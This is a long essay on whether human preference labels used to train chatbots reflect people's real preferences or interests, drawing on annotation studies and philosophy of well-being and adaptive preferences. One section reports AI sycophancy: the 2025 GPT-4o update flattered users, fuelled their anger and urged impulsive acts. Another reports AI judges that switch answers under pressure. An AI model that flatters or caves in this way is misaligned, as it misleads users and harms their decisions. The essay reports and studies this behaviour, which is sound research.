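In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were reversed. Wu gave 50 online workers 20 comparisons each from Anthropic's 2022 data. After half of the choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked the worker to explain what was good about it. Four times per worker, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that identified it as the worker's choice. Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and they first demonstrated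 it with photographs of faces.

These results do not mean that 91 per cent of labels are worthless, because Wu made each swap after the worker had chosen, and ordinary annotation involves no swaps. The workers failed to remember, or to insist on, which of two unfamiliar texts they had just picked. A teacher comparing twenty pairs of essays might miss such a swap and still have judged the essays well. Some workers probably noticed and kept quiet, since nine who had not objected to any swaps described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

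The workers' explanations provide more evidence about the original choices. In 69 of the 200 swaps, the explanation fitted the answer the worker had originally chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen, so something about that answer had evidently mattered to them. In 42 it fitted the answer they had rejected, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either. The 42 are the worrying cases. In one, a worker had picked an account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the substitute as "specific and accurate" for a detail that the first answer did not contain. But people can usually find something to say for either of two passable answers, so a worker who readily defended the substitute may still have slightly preferred the original.

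Repeating a comparison is a better test of whether the original choice reflected a preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then repeated the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent). The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better, though with so few cases that difference could be chance. Paid annotators, who judge replies to strangers' questions rather than their own, may well be less consistent.

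Replacing people with AI judges does not clearly help. Wu had fifteen language models choose between answers, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine corrected the error almost every time, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. Wu then repeated the test with models that had first replied with only a letter and no reasons. The share of false reports that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5 to 52 per cent, which suggests that it had been relying on its own written reasons to catch the error. Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu reported a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91 per cent of the time. All fifteen models are behind the current frontier, and newer ones may do better.

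AI judges also have something like constructed preferences. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that a model's labels could shift when researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, particularly on tasks that call for interpretation.

### The wording of the question and beliefs about the model

Labels can change even when annotators' goals stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle in a game. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching a goal. Someone who fully accepts these rules can still judge two clips either by the points the vehicle collected during the clip or by how well it was driving, and these criteria can favor different clips.

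Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could push people towards either standard by training them in it or by showing them the relevant numbers. Rewording the question alone worked only in some settings. They recommend this kind of steering because a reward model learns more accurately from people who judge in the way its formula assumes. But steering is hard to reconcile with the idea that annotators have authority, since a developer who chooses the question then partly determines the answer. They also cite studies in which people changed their labels because they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it better norms.

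Annotators' labels can also depend on what they believe about the model. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of simulated driving videos, one quicker and one more cautious, and asked for their preferences in order to improve a self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a control group watched neither. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

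This result doesn't suggest that a preference is missing. Someone who wants passengers to arrive alive has good reason to favour the cautious video if the car is still learning and drives badly, and the quicker one if it drives well. But the label then depends on both what the person wants and how they expect the car to drive, and that expectation may be wrong. In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that labels based on the assumption of perfect control taught an unreliable agent to walk too close to cliffs.

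### Which defences of labels hold up

Economists and psychologists can reconcile unstable choices with preferences by using random-utility models, the family that includes the Bradley-Terry formula. In these models, a person who picks A on 75 per cent of occasions has a weak preference for A, and the variation shows how weak it is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to understand a constructed preference, but they object that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference at all.

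The two are hard to tell apart, as the 68 per cent repeat rate illustrates. Suppose people had to pick a side each time. If everyone had an 80 per cent chance of choosing one particular answer each time, they would repeat their choice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If instead people had a firm view in 36 per cent of cases and tossed a coin in the rest, the probability would also be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. A third session would not help, because in both scenarios people would give the same answer all three times in 52 per cent of cases. With a fourth session, the rates would differ only slightly, at 41 per cent in the first scenario and 44 per cent in the second. The random-utility reading is reasonable for close calls between answers that people care about, but a developer who applies it to every split is making an assumption that they cannot confirm from the labels.

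Another defence is that noise averages out, and the evidence for this is good when averaging over many people. *LLMAdBench* (2026) studied preferences about advertising in chatbots' answers. It repeatedly split the human judgments into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 between them. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found similar consistency, though it asked people to judge probabilities, not state preferences. Average ratings from 30 new people had a correlation of 0.98 with the original averages, and those from another 30 people who saw slightly different wording had a correlation of 0.97.

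Reward models can also tolerate a good deal of random error in their training labels. Wu reversed randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's data and trained reward models on the result. With 10 per cent of the labels reversed, accuracy at picking the favoured answer fell by less than one percentage point. But the average gap between the scores of favoured and rejected answers shrank. It halved at 16.3 per cent reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 32.6 per cent for one with 2 billion. Wu considers this dangerous because developers who monitor accuracy would miss the damage.

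The loan example suggests less reason to worry. If one label in five were reversed at random, A would win 65 comparisons in 100 instead of 75, and the score gap would shrink from 1.10 to 0.62, but A would still win. With enough labels, random reversals can't change the order until they reach half of the total. A non-attitude does less harm than a reversal, because a coin toss matches the original label half the time. About a third of the labels would have to be coin tosses to halve the small model's score gap, and about two-thirds to halve the larger model's. Wu did find that reversing the closest 30 per cent of pairs, where people are most likely to be unsure, nearly destroyed the signal. But Wu reversed all of them, whereas people who were merely unsure would have reversed about half.

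Averaging fails when the errors lean the same way. The 75 labels for the warm answer could have come from 60 people who had no view on family loans and clicked the friendlier text, plus 15 of the 40 people who had a view. The other 25 would have favoured the cautious answer. If the 60 had chosen at random instead, the cautious answer would have won by about 55 to 45.

Both patterns appear in PluriHarms. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22 per cent of people scored them more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. For the two requests about the nuclear reactor, 24 per cent scored them that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. A larger pool would have measured that 15-point gap more precisely but would not have made it smaller.

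The strongest defence of preference labels is that many comparisons are easy. In *TaP* (2025), annotators comparing answers to a sample of 300 prompts agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time, even though they could also declare a tie. People with no preferences would not agree that often unless they were all following the same cue. That can happen, and *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) warns that annotators can agree consistently on the wrong thing. Still, the simplest explanation is that one answer was often plainly better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality probably do draw on stable preferences.

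That is enough to justify using labels to teach a model to write clearly and follow instructions. It is weaker support for the claim that labels have authority. Their authority matters only when the developer would otherwise have chosen another answer. Those cases are more likely to involve contested questions, such as whether to lend to the brother, and there a developer needs evidence that its annotators have a view. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that collecting this evidence by repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They also recommend giving annotators an "unsure" button.

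## How preferring an answer differs from wanting something and from having an interest in it

A school bus driver tells a chatbot that his chest tightens when he climbs stairs and eases a few minutes after he sits down. He asks it to tell him it is only indigestion. In answer A, the chatbot agrees that it sounds like indigestion, sympathises about his long shifts and suggests smaller meals. In answer B, it says that tightness that comes with effort and eases with rest is a typical sign of angina, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and tells him to see a doctor urgently and not to drive until he has. An annotator reads both answers and marks A as the preferred one.

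Even if the annotator would make the same choice next week, that choice could mean several things. It could be a judgment about which answer best fits the guideline. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT put helpfulness first at one stage and truthfulness first at another. An annotator who took helpfulness to mean doing what the user asked would choose A under the first instruction and B under the second, without changing their mind about chest pain. The choice could also express a personal liking for A's kinder tone.

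Or the annotator may have been trying to work out what the driver would want if he understood his symptom (his informed preference) or what would be good for him (his interest). Both would usually favour B, but they can differ. A driver who watched his father die slowly on a cardiac ward might know exactly what angina is and still prefer not to hear about it, so his informed preference would favour A even though his interest in staying alive would favour B.

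An annotator's verdict on an answer, or liking for it, is a fact about the annotator. The driver is a stranger to the annotator, so a label is evidence of his informed preference or his interest only if the annotator judged well, which here means recognising angina.

Lay people may find that hard. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 96 participants rated answers to questions from a telemedicine site without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. Four physicians had already sorted the AI answers by accuracy. Participants called 87 per cent of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81 per cent of the doctors' answers and 95 per cent of the accurate AI ones. They also said they were about as likely to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors'.

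These figures probably overstate the problem. An answer could count as low-accuracy if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers below the doctors', while physicians who didn't know saw no significant difference. Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may have lowered the scores those answers received.

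People may also rate answers by different standards from the ones they endorse. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 191 people who look after children what matters in a chatbot's medical advice. Participants put accuracy and credibility first, but when they then rated answers about childhood infections, their overall satisfaction depended most on how useful an answer seemed. They could only rate how accurate the answers appeared, so the survey doesn't show that they would have been satisfied with false ones.

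### Judging how well an answer does its job

Many labels may only record how well an answer meets a standard. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that annotators mostly give "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. Someone can judge that a knife is good because it cuts well, without wanting a knife. Annotators who say which answer is more helpful or follows the instructions better are judging how good it is as an assistant's answer. They need not want that answer themselves or think that it would improve anyone's life. On this view, a model learns standards such as harmlessness from the labels, and developers are wrong to say that the method aligns it with human preferences.

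Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a survey on whether users would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Adding up their answers is a reasonable way to measure how much people would enjoy the model, but a poor way to find out whether they think it should exist, because they were not asked to consider the law or the writers.

The argument fits the two 2022 pipelines well, since OpenAI and Anthropic both asked their annotators about qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It fits less well when a chatbot's users press a thumbs-up button or vote for whichever of two answers they like, because nobody has asked them to judge in a particular role.

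If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, premise 2 is false of many labels, but those labels may be more useful as a result. An annotator who has never met the bus driver can't say what he would like, but may well know what a competent adviser should say to him. Judgments about a role can also be mistaken in a way that likes and dislikes can't. A good adviser does not tell someone with angina that he has indigestion, so an annotator who picks A as the better advice has made an error, which a developer can correct with a cardiologist's help.

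Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a good general-purpose assistant as one that is unsure what the user values and does not assume that a preference in one setting carries over to another. When the person faces a hard choice, it would help them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It would put the person's lasting values ahead of some of their immediate requests, and refuse to harm others. In the case of the brother's loan, this view favours an answer that explains the risks and leaves the decision to the user. The bus driver also has a decision to make, but an assistant that left open the medical question of what his symptom might mean would be withholding information he needs to decide.

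But a role's standards do not always serve the customer or user. Many shops expect a good sales assistant to sell customers more than they came for, and a company could define a good chatbot as one that people keep returning to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant. Until it does, labels can show which standard the annotators applied, but not whether it was the right one.

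### What an AI system could aim at

The philosopher Iason Gabriel set out six possible targets for an AI system in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). The bus driver's message shows how much they can differ.

| Target | What the system does | Its reply to the bus driver |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Says that it is indigestion |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means it to do | Depends on whether he wants information or comfort |
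| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Reassures him, if he has closed every chat that gave him a warning |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Warns him, unless he would still rather not know |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the user | Warns him and urges him to get treatment |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Warns him, partly because of the children on his bus |

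Preference labels most resemble revealed preferences, since both are records of choices. Gabriel sees no clear reason to give revealed preferences any authority. People want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or too little concern for the future. They have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. They may also have learned to expect too little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an "emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not enough.

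Choices are also hard to interpret because many different sets of desires would explain the same behaviour. The driver may close warnings because he is afraid of dying or because he finds them badly written. A better-written warning would help in the second case but perhaps not in the first.

Gabriel mostly discusses one person using one system, so the preferences at least belong to the user. An annotator's label instead records a choice between two answers to someone else's problem. Whatever authority people have over their own lives does not obviously extend to a stranger choosing for them.

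### What people would want if they knew more

Several philosophers and economists have tried to define a person's good as what the person would want under better conditions. The economist John Harsanyi appealed to the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt considered a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. Peter Railton added a step, asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual, less informed person to want.

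Railton's step matters because knowledge changes what people need. If the bus driver knew everything a cardiologist knows, he would have no use for answer B and might prefer a discussion of recent drug trials. That is no reason to send the actual driver such a discussion. If his informed self were asked what the actual driver should read, he would probably choose two plain sentences telling him to see a doctor.

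Critics reply that the driver's informed self, having absorbed every relevant fact, including what it is like to live each of the lives open to him, would have a different character and might find his actual life dull or pitiable. It is unclear why the driver should care what that self wants for him. Giving the informed self less information would keep it more like him, but would also leave out facts that might bear on his good. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable, partly because living one life changes how the next would feel, so nobody could sample them all and compare them fairly.

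This objection is much stronger against a theory of what makes a whole life good than against a judgment about one answer. The driver needs to learn only one fact to see why B is better, and learning it would not make him a different person. Most advice people seek from chatbots is probably more like his case than like a choice among entire lives, though questions about whether to have children or change religion are exceptions.

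The other main objection is that nobody can observe what the informed self would choose. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* responds to this objection, among others. One possible reply is that a theory of a person's good can be true even if we can't measure what it describes. That would not help a developer, who needs something to record. The developer can get closer to the informed choice by giving annotators the medical facts before they choose, but then whoever selects the facts influences the result. As Gabriel notes, a developer who makes this kind of correction is no longer simply reading people's preferences from their behaviour.

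A well-informed person can still want to hurt someone or act imprudently. An informed preference also need not be about the person's own good. The driver might choose B for the sake of the children on his bus, even if he doesn't care about his own health.

### Interests, and "real" interests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes three kinds of theory about what is ultimately good for a person. Hedonists say it is pleasure, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists say that certain things, such as friendship, make a life go better whether or not the person wants them. Gabriel's examples of such goods include health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth.

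*The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* explains a standard weakness of each approach. Desire theories have to deal with defective desires, and objective theories risk being alienating, because they can count something as good for people who don't care about it at all. Hybrid theories try to avoid both problems by requiring that a thing be objectively valuable and that the person have a favourable attitude towards it.

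A developer often does not need to settle this dispute. An untreated heart condition threatens the driver's future pleasures, most of his plans and his health, so all three theories normally favour B. The loan is harder because an objective list includes both financial security and a good relationship with one's brother, but does not specify how much of one to give up for the other. The user seems the right person to weigh them.

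Two political theorists connected people's "real interests" to the conditions under which they choose. Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that power can work by shaping what people want, so that they never see a conflict with those who hold it. For Lukes, their real interests were what they would choose if they were free of that power and relatively autonomous. In his 1981 work on critical theory, Raymond Geuss considered the similar idea that people's true interests are the ones they would form if they had adequate knowledge and were free from coercion. Both accounts differ from an objective list because they leave open what people would choose. They also require more than information. If, to keep its drivers at work, the bus company had told them for years that chest pain is nearly always heartburn, the company would have partly caused the driver's wish for reassurance.

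Claiming to know other people's real interests is dangerous because the claim can be used to overrule them. Lukes later accepted that no single set of real interests could be definitive. A developer who rejects annotators' labels by appealing to users' real interests therefore needs some evidence from the users themselves, and cannot assume that free people would agree with the company.

### Evidence from flattering advice

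The best-studied gap between what people favour and what serves them is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

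The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". For example, suppose the primary signal scores answer B one point above A, and the thumbs signal scores A three points above B. If the primary signal has 90 per cent of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10, B leads by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the primary signal's share falls to 70 per cent, A leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either answer.

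Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company followed the users and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode shows that a company can regret acting on sincere approval. The effect of the clicks cannot be separated from that of the other changes OpenAI made at the same time. The clicks also came from users rating replies to their own messages, while paid annotators usually rate replies to strangers.

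In a controlled experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Half talked to a model that endorsed their actions and half to a model that did not. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again.

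The experiment had no neutral condition, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism by the other model. It also wasn't established who was at fault in these conflicts, and a person who was in the right may have no reason to apologise.

Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, addressed the second problem by using conflicts in which Reddit users had voted one person in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read a single reply. The results went in the same direction, and participants again rated the flattering reply as better. But the standard for a bad answer was itself a crowd's vote, so the experiments compared the judgments of people who imagined being in the quarrel with those of people looking on. The onlookers judged the person more harshly. This suggests that paid annotators, who look on at strangers' conversations,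 may be less drawn to flattery than users are.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people hold short conversations about a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled. They then asked people to pick one to continue with and explain why. The sycophantic AI was picked by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI more often said that its advice was objective.

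So a majority picked the sycophantic AI, but apparently not for its advice. People can reasonably want sympathy from a conversation. The problem arises when a developer treats their choice as a judgment that the advice was better and uses it to train an AI to give advice.

The same researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, some of whom discussed personal matters with an AI four times a week. People with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied afterward with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They did not spend less time with others, and their mood was no different. Uncritical support was likely to do harm on the topics they discussed, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller. The study is good evidence that people can enjoy each conversation without being better off for it, and weaker evidence of lasting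 damage.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found much less to worry about. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, recorded which way each person leaned, and then let some of them consult an AI. The AI offered 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the experts surveyed, 82 per cent had expected it to drive them apart. The AI also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. When the researchers made the AI even more flattering, people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

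The findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it, and people may like being agreed with only up to a point. The decisions also differed, and learning that they have misjudged an investment hurts people's opinion of themselves less than learning that they have wronged a friend. Preference labels are therefore likely to be a worse guide to good advice when people's opinion of themselves is at stake than when they mainly want to get something right.

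### The case for deferring to what people pick

People usually know more about their own lives than anyone who advises them. John Stuart Mill made this a central argument for liberty in 1859. The user whose brother wants money, for example, knows whether the brother lost a job or gambled away the last loan, and what a refusal would do to the family. A developer who decides that the user's preference for the warm answer is unwise knows none of this.

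A developer who overrides people's choices for their own good might wrong them, even if the developer is right about what is good for them. Overriding them in this way is paternalistic because it treats them as unfit to run their own lives.

These are good arguments for deferring to users about their own affairs, but weak ones for deferring to annotators. The annotator doesn't know the brother either, and a developer who discards the annotator's label has not interfered in the annotator's life. An answer also isn't paternalistic just because the user would not have picked it. The bus driver is free to ignore either answer, but with Answer A he would be deciding on the basis of a falsehood. A model would be paternalistic if it lectured him about his diet when he had asked it to be brief, or if it refused to discuss the loan because the user might decide badly.

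The driver who would rather not know is a harder case because doctors often respect a patient's wish not to hear a diagnosis. If only his health were at risk, it might be reasonable to let him choose whether to hear what the symptom could mean. But he drives a bus full of children, and his right to decide about his own life doesn't include putting theirs at risk.

A more practical argument for deference is that developers who don't follow people's choices will often follow their own taste. OpenAI says its expert testers rely partly on "judgment and taste". Their doubts about an April 2025 update proved sound, but outsiders know about that case because the launch went wrong. If testers had blocked an update that users would have had good reason to like, nobody outside the company would have heard of it, so one rollback can't show that designers are usually better judges than users.

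Users also helped to expose the problem. Their feedback in the two days after the launch was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. People's first clicks can conflict with their views after longer use, and a developer who wants to defer to users has to decide which to count.

Their later views have a better claim, because people hold them after seeing how the advice turned out. A developer could ask the bus driver what he thinks of the answer a month after he read it. If a doctor has examined him by then, his reply would be about the best evidence anyone can get of his informed preference. But hindsight can also distort people's views. A driver who received answer A and had indigestion would probably praise it, although it was careless advice, and a driver whom it harmed badly might have died before anyone could ask him.

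## Preferences formed under deprivation or influence

The bus driver with chest pain lacked a medical fact that any doctor could have supplied. Other people have all the facts they need and still ask for very little, because they have never been able to get more. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if few or bad options shaped it. An annotator with adaptive preferences could give sincere, stable and well-informed labels that are still a poor guide to anyone's interests.

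The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" with a fable. A fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster points out in *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) that a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping this fox away from the grapes. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his preference can't justify keeping him away.

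The economist Amartya Sen saw the same problem in measuring poverty by happiness. Ingrid Robeyns's *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts) quotes his observation that a hungry, ill and homeless person can still score high on happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber, 2017) discusses two such cases from India that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described. A woman called Jayamma hauled bricks at a kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work, and she did not complain. In Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women in a village without reliable clean water apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to question it. They then began demanding water, electricity and a health visitor.

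The philosopher Serene Khader finds Elster's account too narrow for cases like these. Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and probably would not have formed in better conditions.

### Adapting, learning and making do

An office cleaner who has never applied to become a supervisor may have seen that nobody from her background gets promoted, and have come to find the job unappealing without noticing why. That is adaptation in Elster's sense. Or she may have covered for a supervisor for a month and learned that the work is dull. She may also know that promotion is closed to her and have deliberately put her ambition into her choir, which Elster calls character planning. Or she may want the job badly but keep quiet because her manager punishes people who ask, in which case her preference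 hasn't changed and she is choosing sensibly among bad options. In all four cases, her employer's records would show only that she did not apply.

Elster separates adaptation from character planning partly by saying that adaptation is unconscious. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, replies that most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for food or sleep, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Colburn's narrower criterion is that the explanation must be hidden from the person who holds the preference in order to be true. The cleaner can't believe that supervising is unappealing on its merits while recognising that she believes it only because the job is out of reach. Once she sees the explanation, she either loses the preference or needs another reason for it. Character planning has no such hidden explanation, because the planner knows what she is doing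 and why.

### The argument against labels shaped by hardship

The case against treating such labels as a guide to people's interests runs as follows.

1. Unjust conditions shape some of people's preferences.
2. Preferences shaped in this way are poor guides to interests.
3. Some preference labels express preferences of this kind.
4. So those labels are poor guides to interests.

Some evidence suggests that hardship shapes preferences. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a long-running study of people born in Britain in 1970. It found that among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. This doesn't prove that their wants had changed, since a teenager whose parents need another wage may leave school while still wanting to stay. David Clark, writing about poorer countries, concluded that the evidence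 gives only limited support to the idea that people adapt to deprivation.

Baber also thinks that real adaptation is less common than philosophers suppose. For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose, so people can prefer things they have stopped longing for. On this view, the fox still preferred the grapes, because he would have jumped for them if they had come within reach. Jayamma would take a better job if she could get one, and just doesn't waste energy on being angry. Baber complains that Nussbaum drew conclusions about Jayamma's idea of her own rights without discussing it with her. The complaint is fair, but Baber is also inferring what Jayamma would do.

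Another objection to treating preferences formed under hardship as poor guides is that every preference has causes. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader compares a girl who has grown up believing that women should not earn an income with a boy who has grown up believing that he should earn one because he is male. Both learned these beliefs from the people around them. If socialisation discredits her preference, it also discredits his, and probably everyone else's.

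The natural reply is that the kind of cause matters. Colburn gives the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. Viewers leave their seats wanting ice cream and would say they want it because it is nice, but the advertisements caused the desire without involving their judgment. Though a friend's recommendation is also a cause, it works by giving them a reason they can assess. This reply separates some influences from others, but it shows only that the viewers didn't decide for themselves. They might still enjoy the ice cream. Similarly, a person who grew up poor may love lentils because there was nothing else to eat, and lentils are still good for them.

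A sceptic can therefore argue that adaptation is never what makes an adaptive preference bad. Khader's definition partly supports this, because it requires the preference to conflict with basic flourishing, which would be a problem whatever the preference's origin. One answer, from *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, is that some adaptive preferences involve a specific error of reasoning, in which people change the content of the reasons behind their new preference. For example, the cleaner may still say she wants a good job, but she may once have meant a job with prospects and now mean any steady job. This seems right about some cases. In the others, a preference's origin in hardship is a reason to examine it more closely, but does not show that it is mistaken.

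The claim that labels contain such preferences has the least direct support. The research on adaptation concerns schooling, marriage and work, which are very different from rating chatbots. An annotator's hard life is unlikely to affect which of two computer programs she thinks is clearer, but it could easily affect what she considers polite, how much help she thinks people are entitled to, or whether she finds it normal for a boss to read an employee's messages. When she applies these standards to answers meant for strangers, the developer may train the model to treat millions of people the way she has learned to expect to be treated.

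### The objection from agency

Describing poor people's preferences as defective can wrong them further, because it gives others a reason not to listen. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts that these women say openly that seclusion limits their education and makes them dependent on men. They also value the modesty it signifies and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating them as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader 2020) notes that some of them also depend on income from a shrine that attracts visitors partly because the women appear pure. An outsider who ended the practice to free them could therefore leave them poorer.

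Khader gives examples of what happens when reformers don't ask people why they make their choices. Girls in some poor countries leave school early to marry, and policymakers have responded by trying to raise their aspirations. But the girls had said that there were no decent jobs for those who finished school. In other places, the real problem was violence at school. Some programmes made things worse by denying small loans to girls who had left.

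The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Khader's 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, describes three mistakes that Khader warns outsiders against. Outsiders may take a choice among bad options for a deep preference. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV infection because refusing her husband would mean losing his income and her safety. Or they may see deprivation in a way of life that is only unfamiliar.

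These are good reasons for caution, but they don't rule out distorted preferences. The reviewer accuses Khader of inferring what autonomy is from what it would be harmful to say. The claim that people have internalised their own mistreatment may be true even if telling them so would be insulting and counterproductive. Khader accepts that adaptive preferences exist. The dispute is mostly about whether to describe them as failures of self-government or as preferences that are bad for the people who hold them.

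The objection also only partly applies to annotators, because discarding a label does not interfere with the annotator's own life. The point about knowledge applies more fully, since people who have spent years dealing with a difficult employer often see risks in advice that comfortable designers miss. Comfort also shapes preferences. Someone used to deference may find an ordinary, direct answer rude, and a developer who looks for distortion only in poor annotators' labels will leave that distortion in the data.

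### Tests for a suspect preference

A developer who wants to distinguish adaptation from other explanations of a preference has to ask how the preference would respond to a change, such as better options. If the kiln offered Jayamma a better job and she took it the same day, her silence had been resignation or prudence, and Baber would be right about her. If she turned it down, she could have adapted, but she could also like her workmates or distrust the offer. The test is therefore better at ruling out adaptation than at proving it. It is hard to run when the options are jobs or marriages, but easy when they are two paragraphs of text.

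An easier test is to give people information and see whether their preferences change. The women in Andhra Pradesh began protesting for clean water after the government programme. Nussbaum says the programme challenged their entrenched preferences, while Baber says they had always preferred clean water and only needed to learn that they could get it. The protests fit both accounts, but on either one, the women's earlier silence was a bad guide to what would help them. The test fails when people already know the facts. Vasanti, another of the women Nussbaum describes, didn't need to be told that her husband's violence was harmful. She called it "painful and bad" but still regarded it as something women have to put up with.

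Colburn's criterion suggests testing a preference by telling the person where it came from. The preference may well survive, since a cinemagoer who hears about the hidden advertisements can go on wanting ice cream. It passes only if the person still has a reason for it that they accept, rather than now experiencing it as an unwelcome craving. But Vasanti's preference could pass too, since she seems to know that she tolerates the violence because she depends on her husband. The test detects manipulation and self-deception, but it can miss domination that the person is aware of.

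Asking people whether they endorse their preference on reflection doesn't solve the problem, because hardship can shape how they reflect. Colburn takes an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, of a wife who hates washing the dishes but wishes she didn't hate it, because she was raised to believe that wives should want to obey. If she reflects, she will side with that belief over her dislike of the dishes, even though the dislike seems healthier.

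If a preference disappears when people get better options, learn a relevant fact or find out how they came to hold it, it is weak evidence of their interests, though no single result is conclusive. A preference that survives all three changes deserves considerable deference, even if outsiders find it strange.

### A condescending answer

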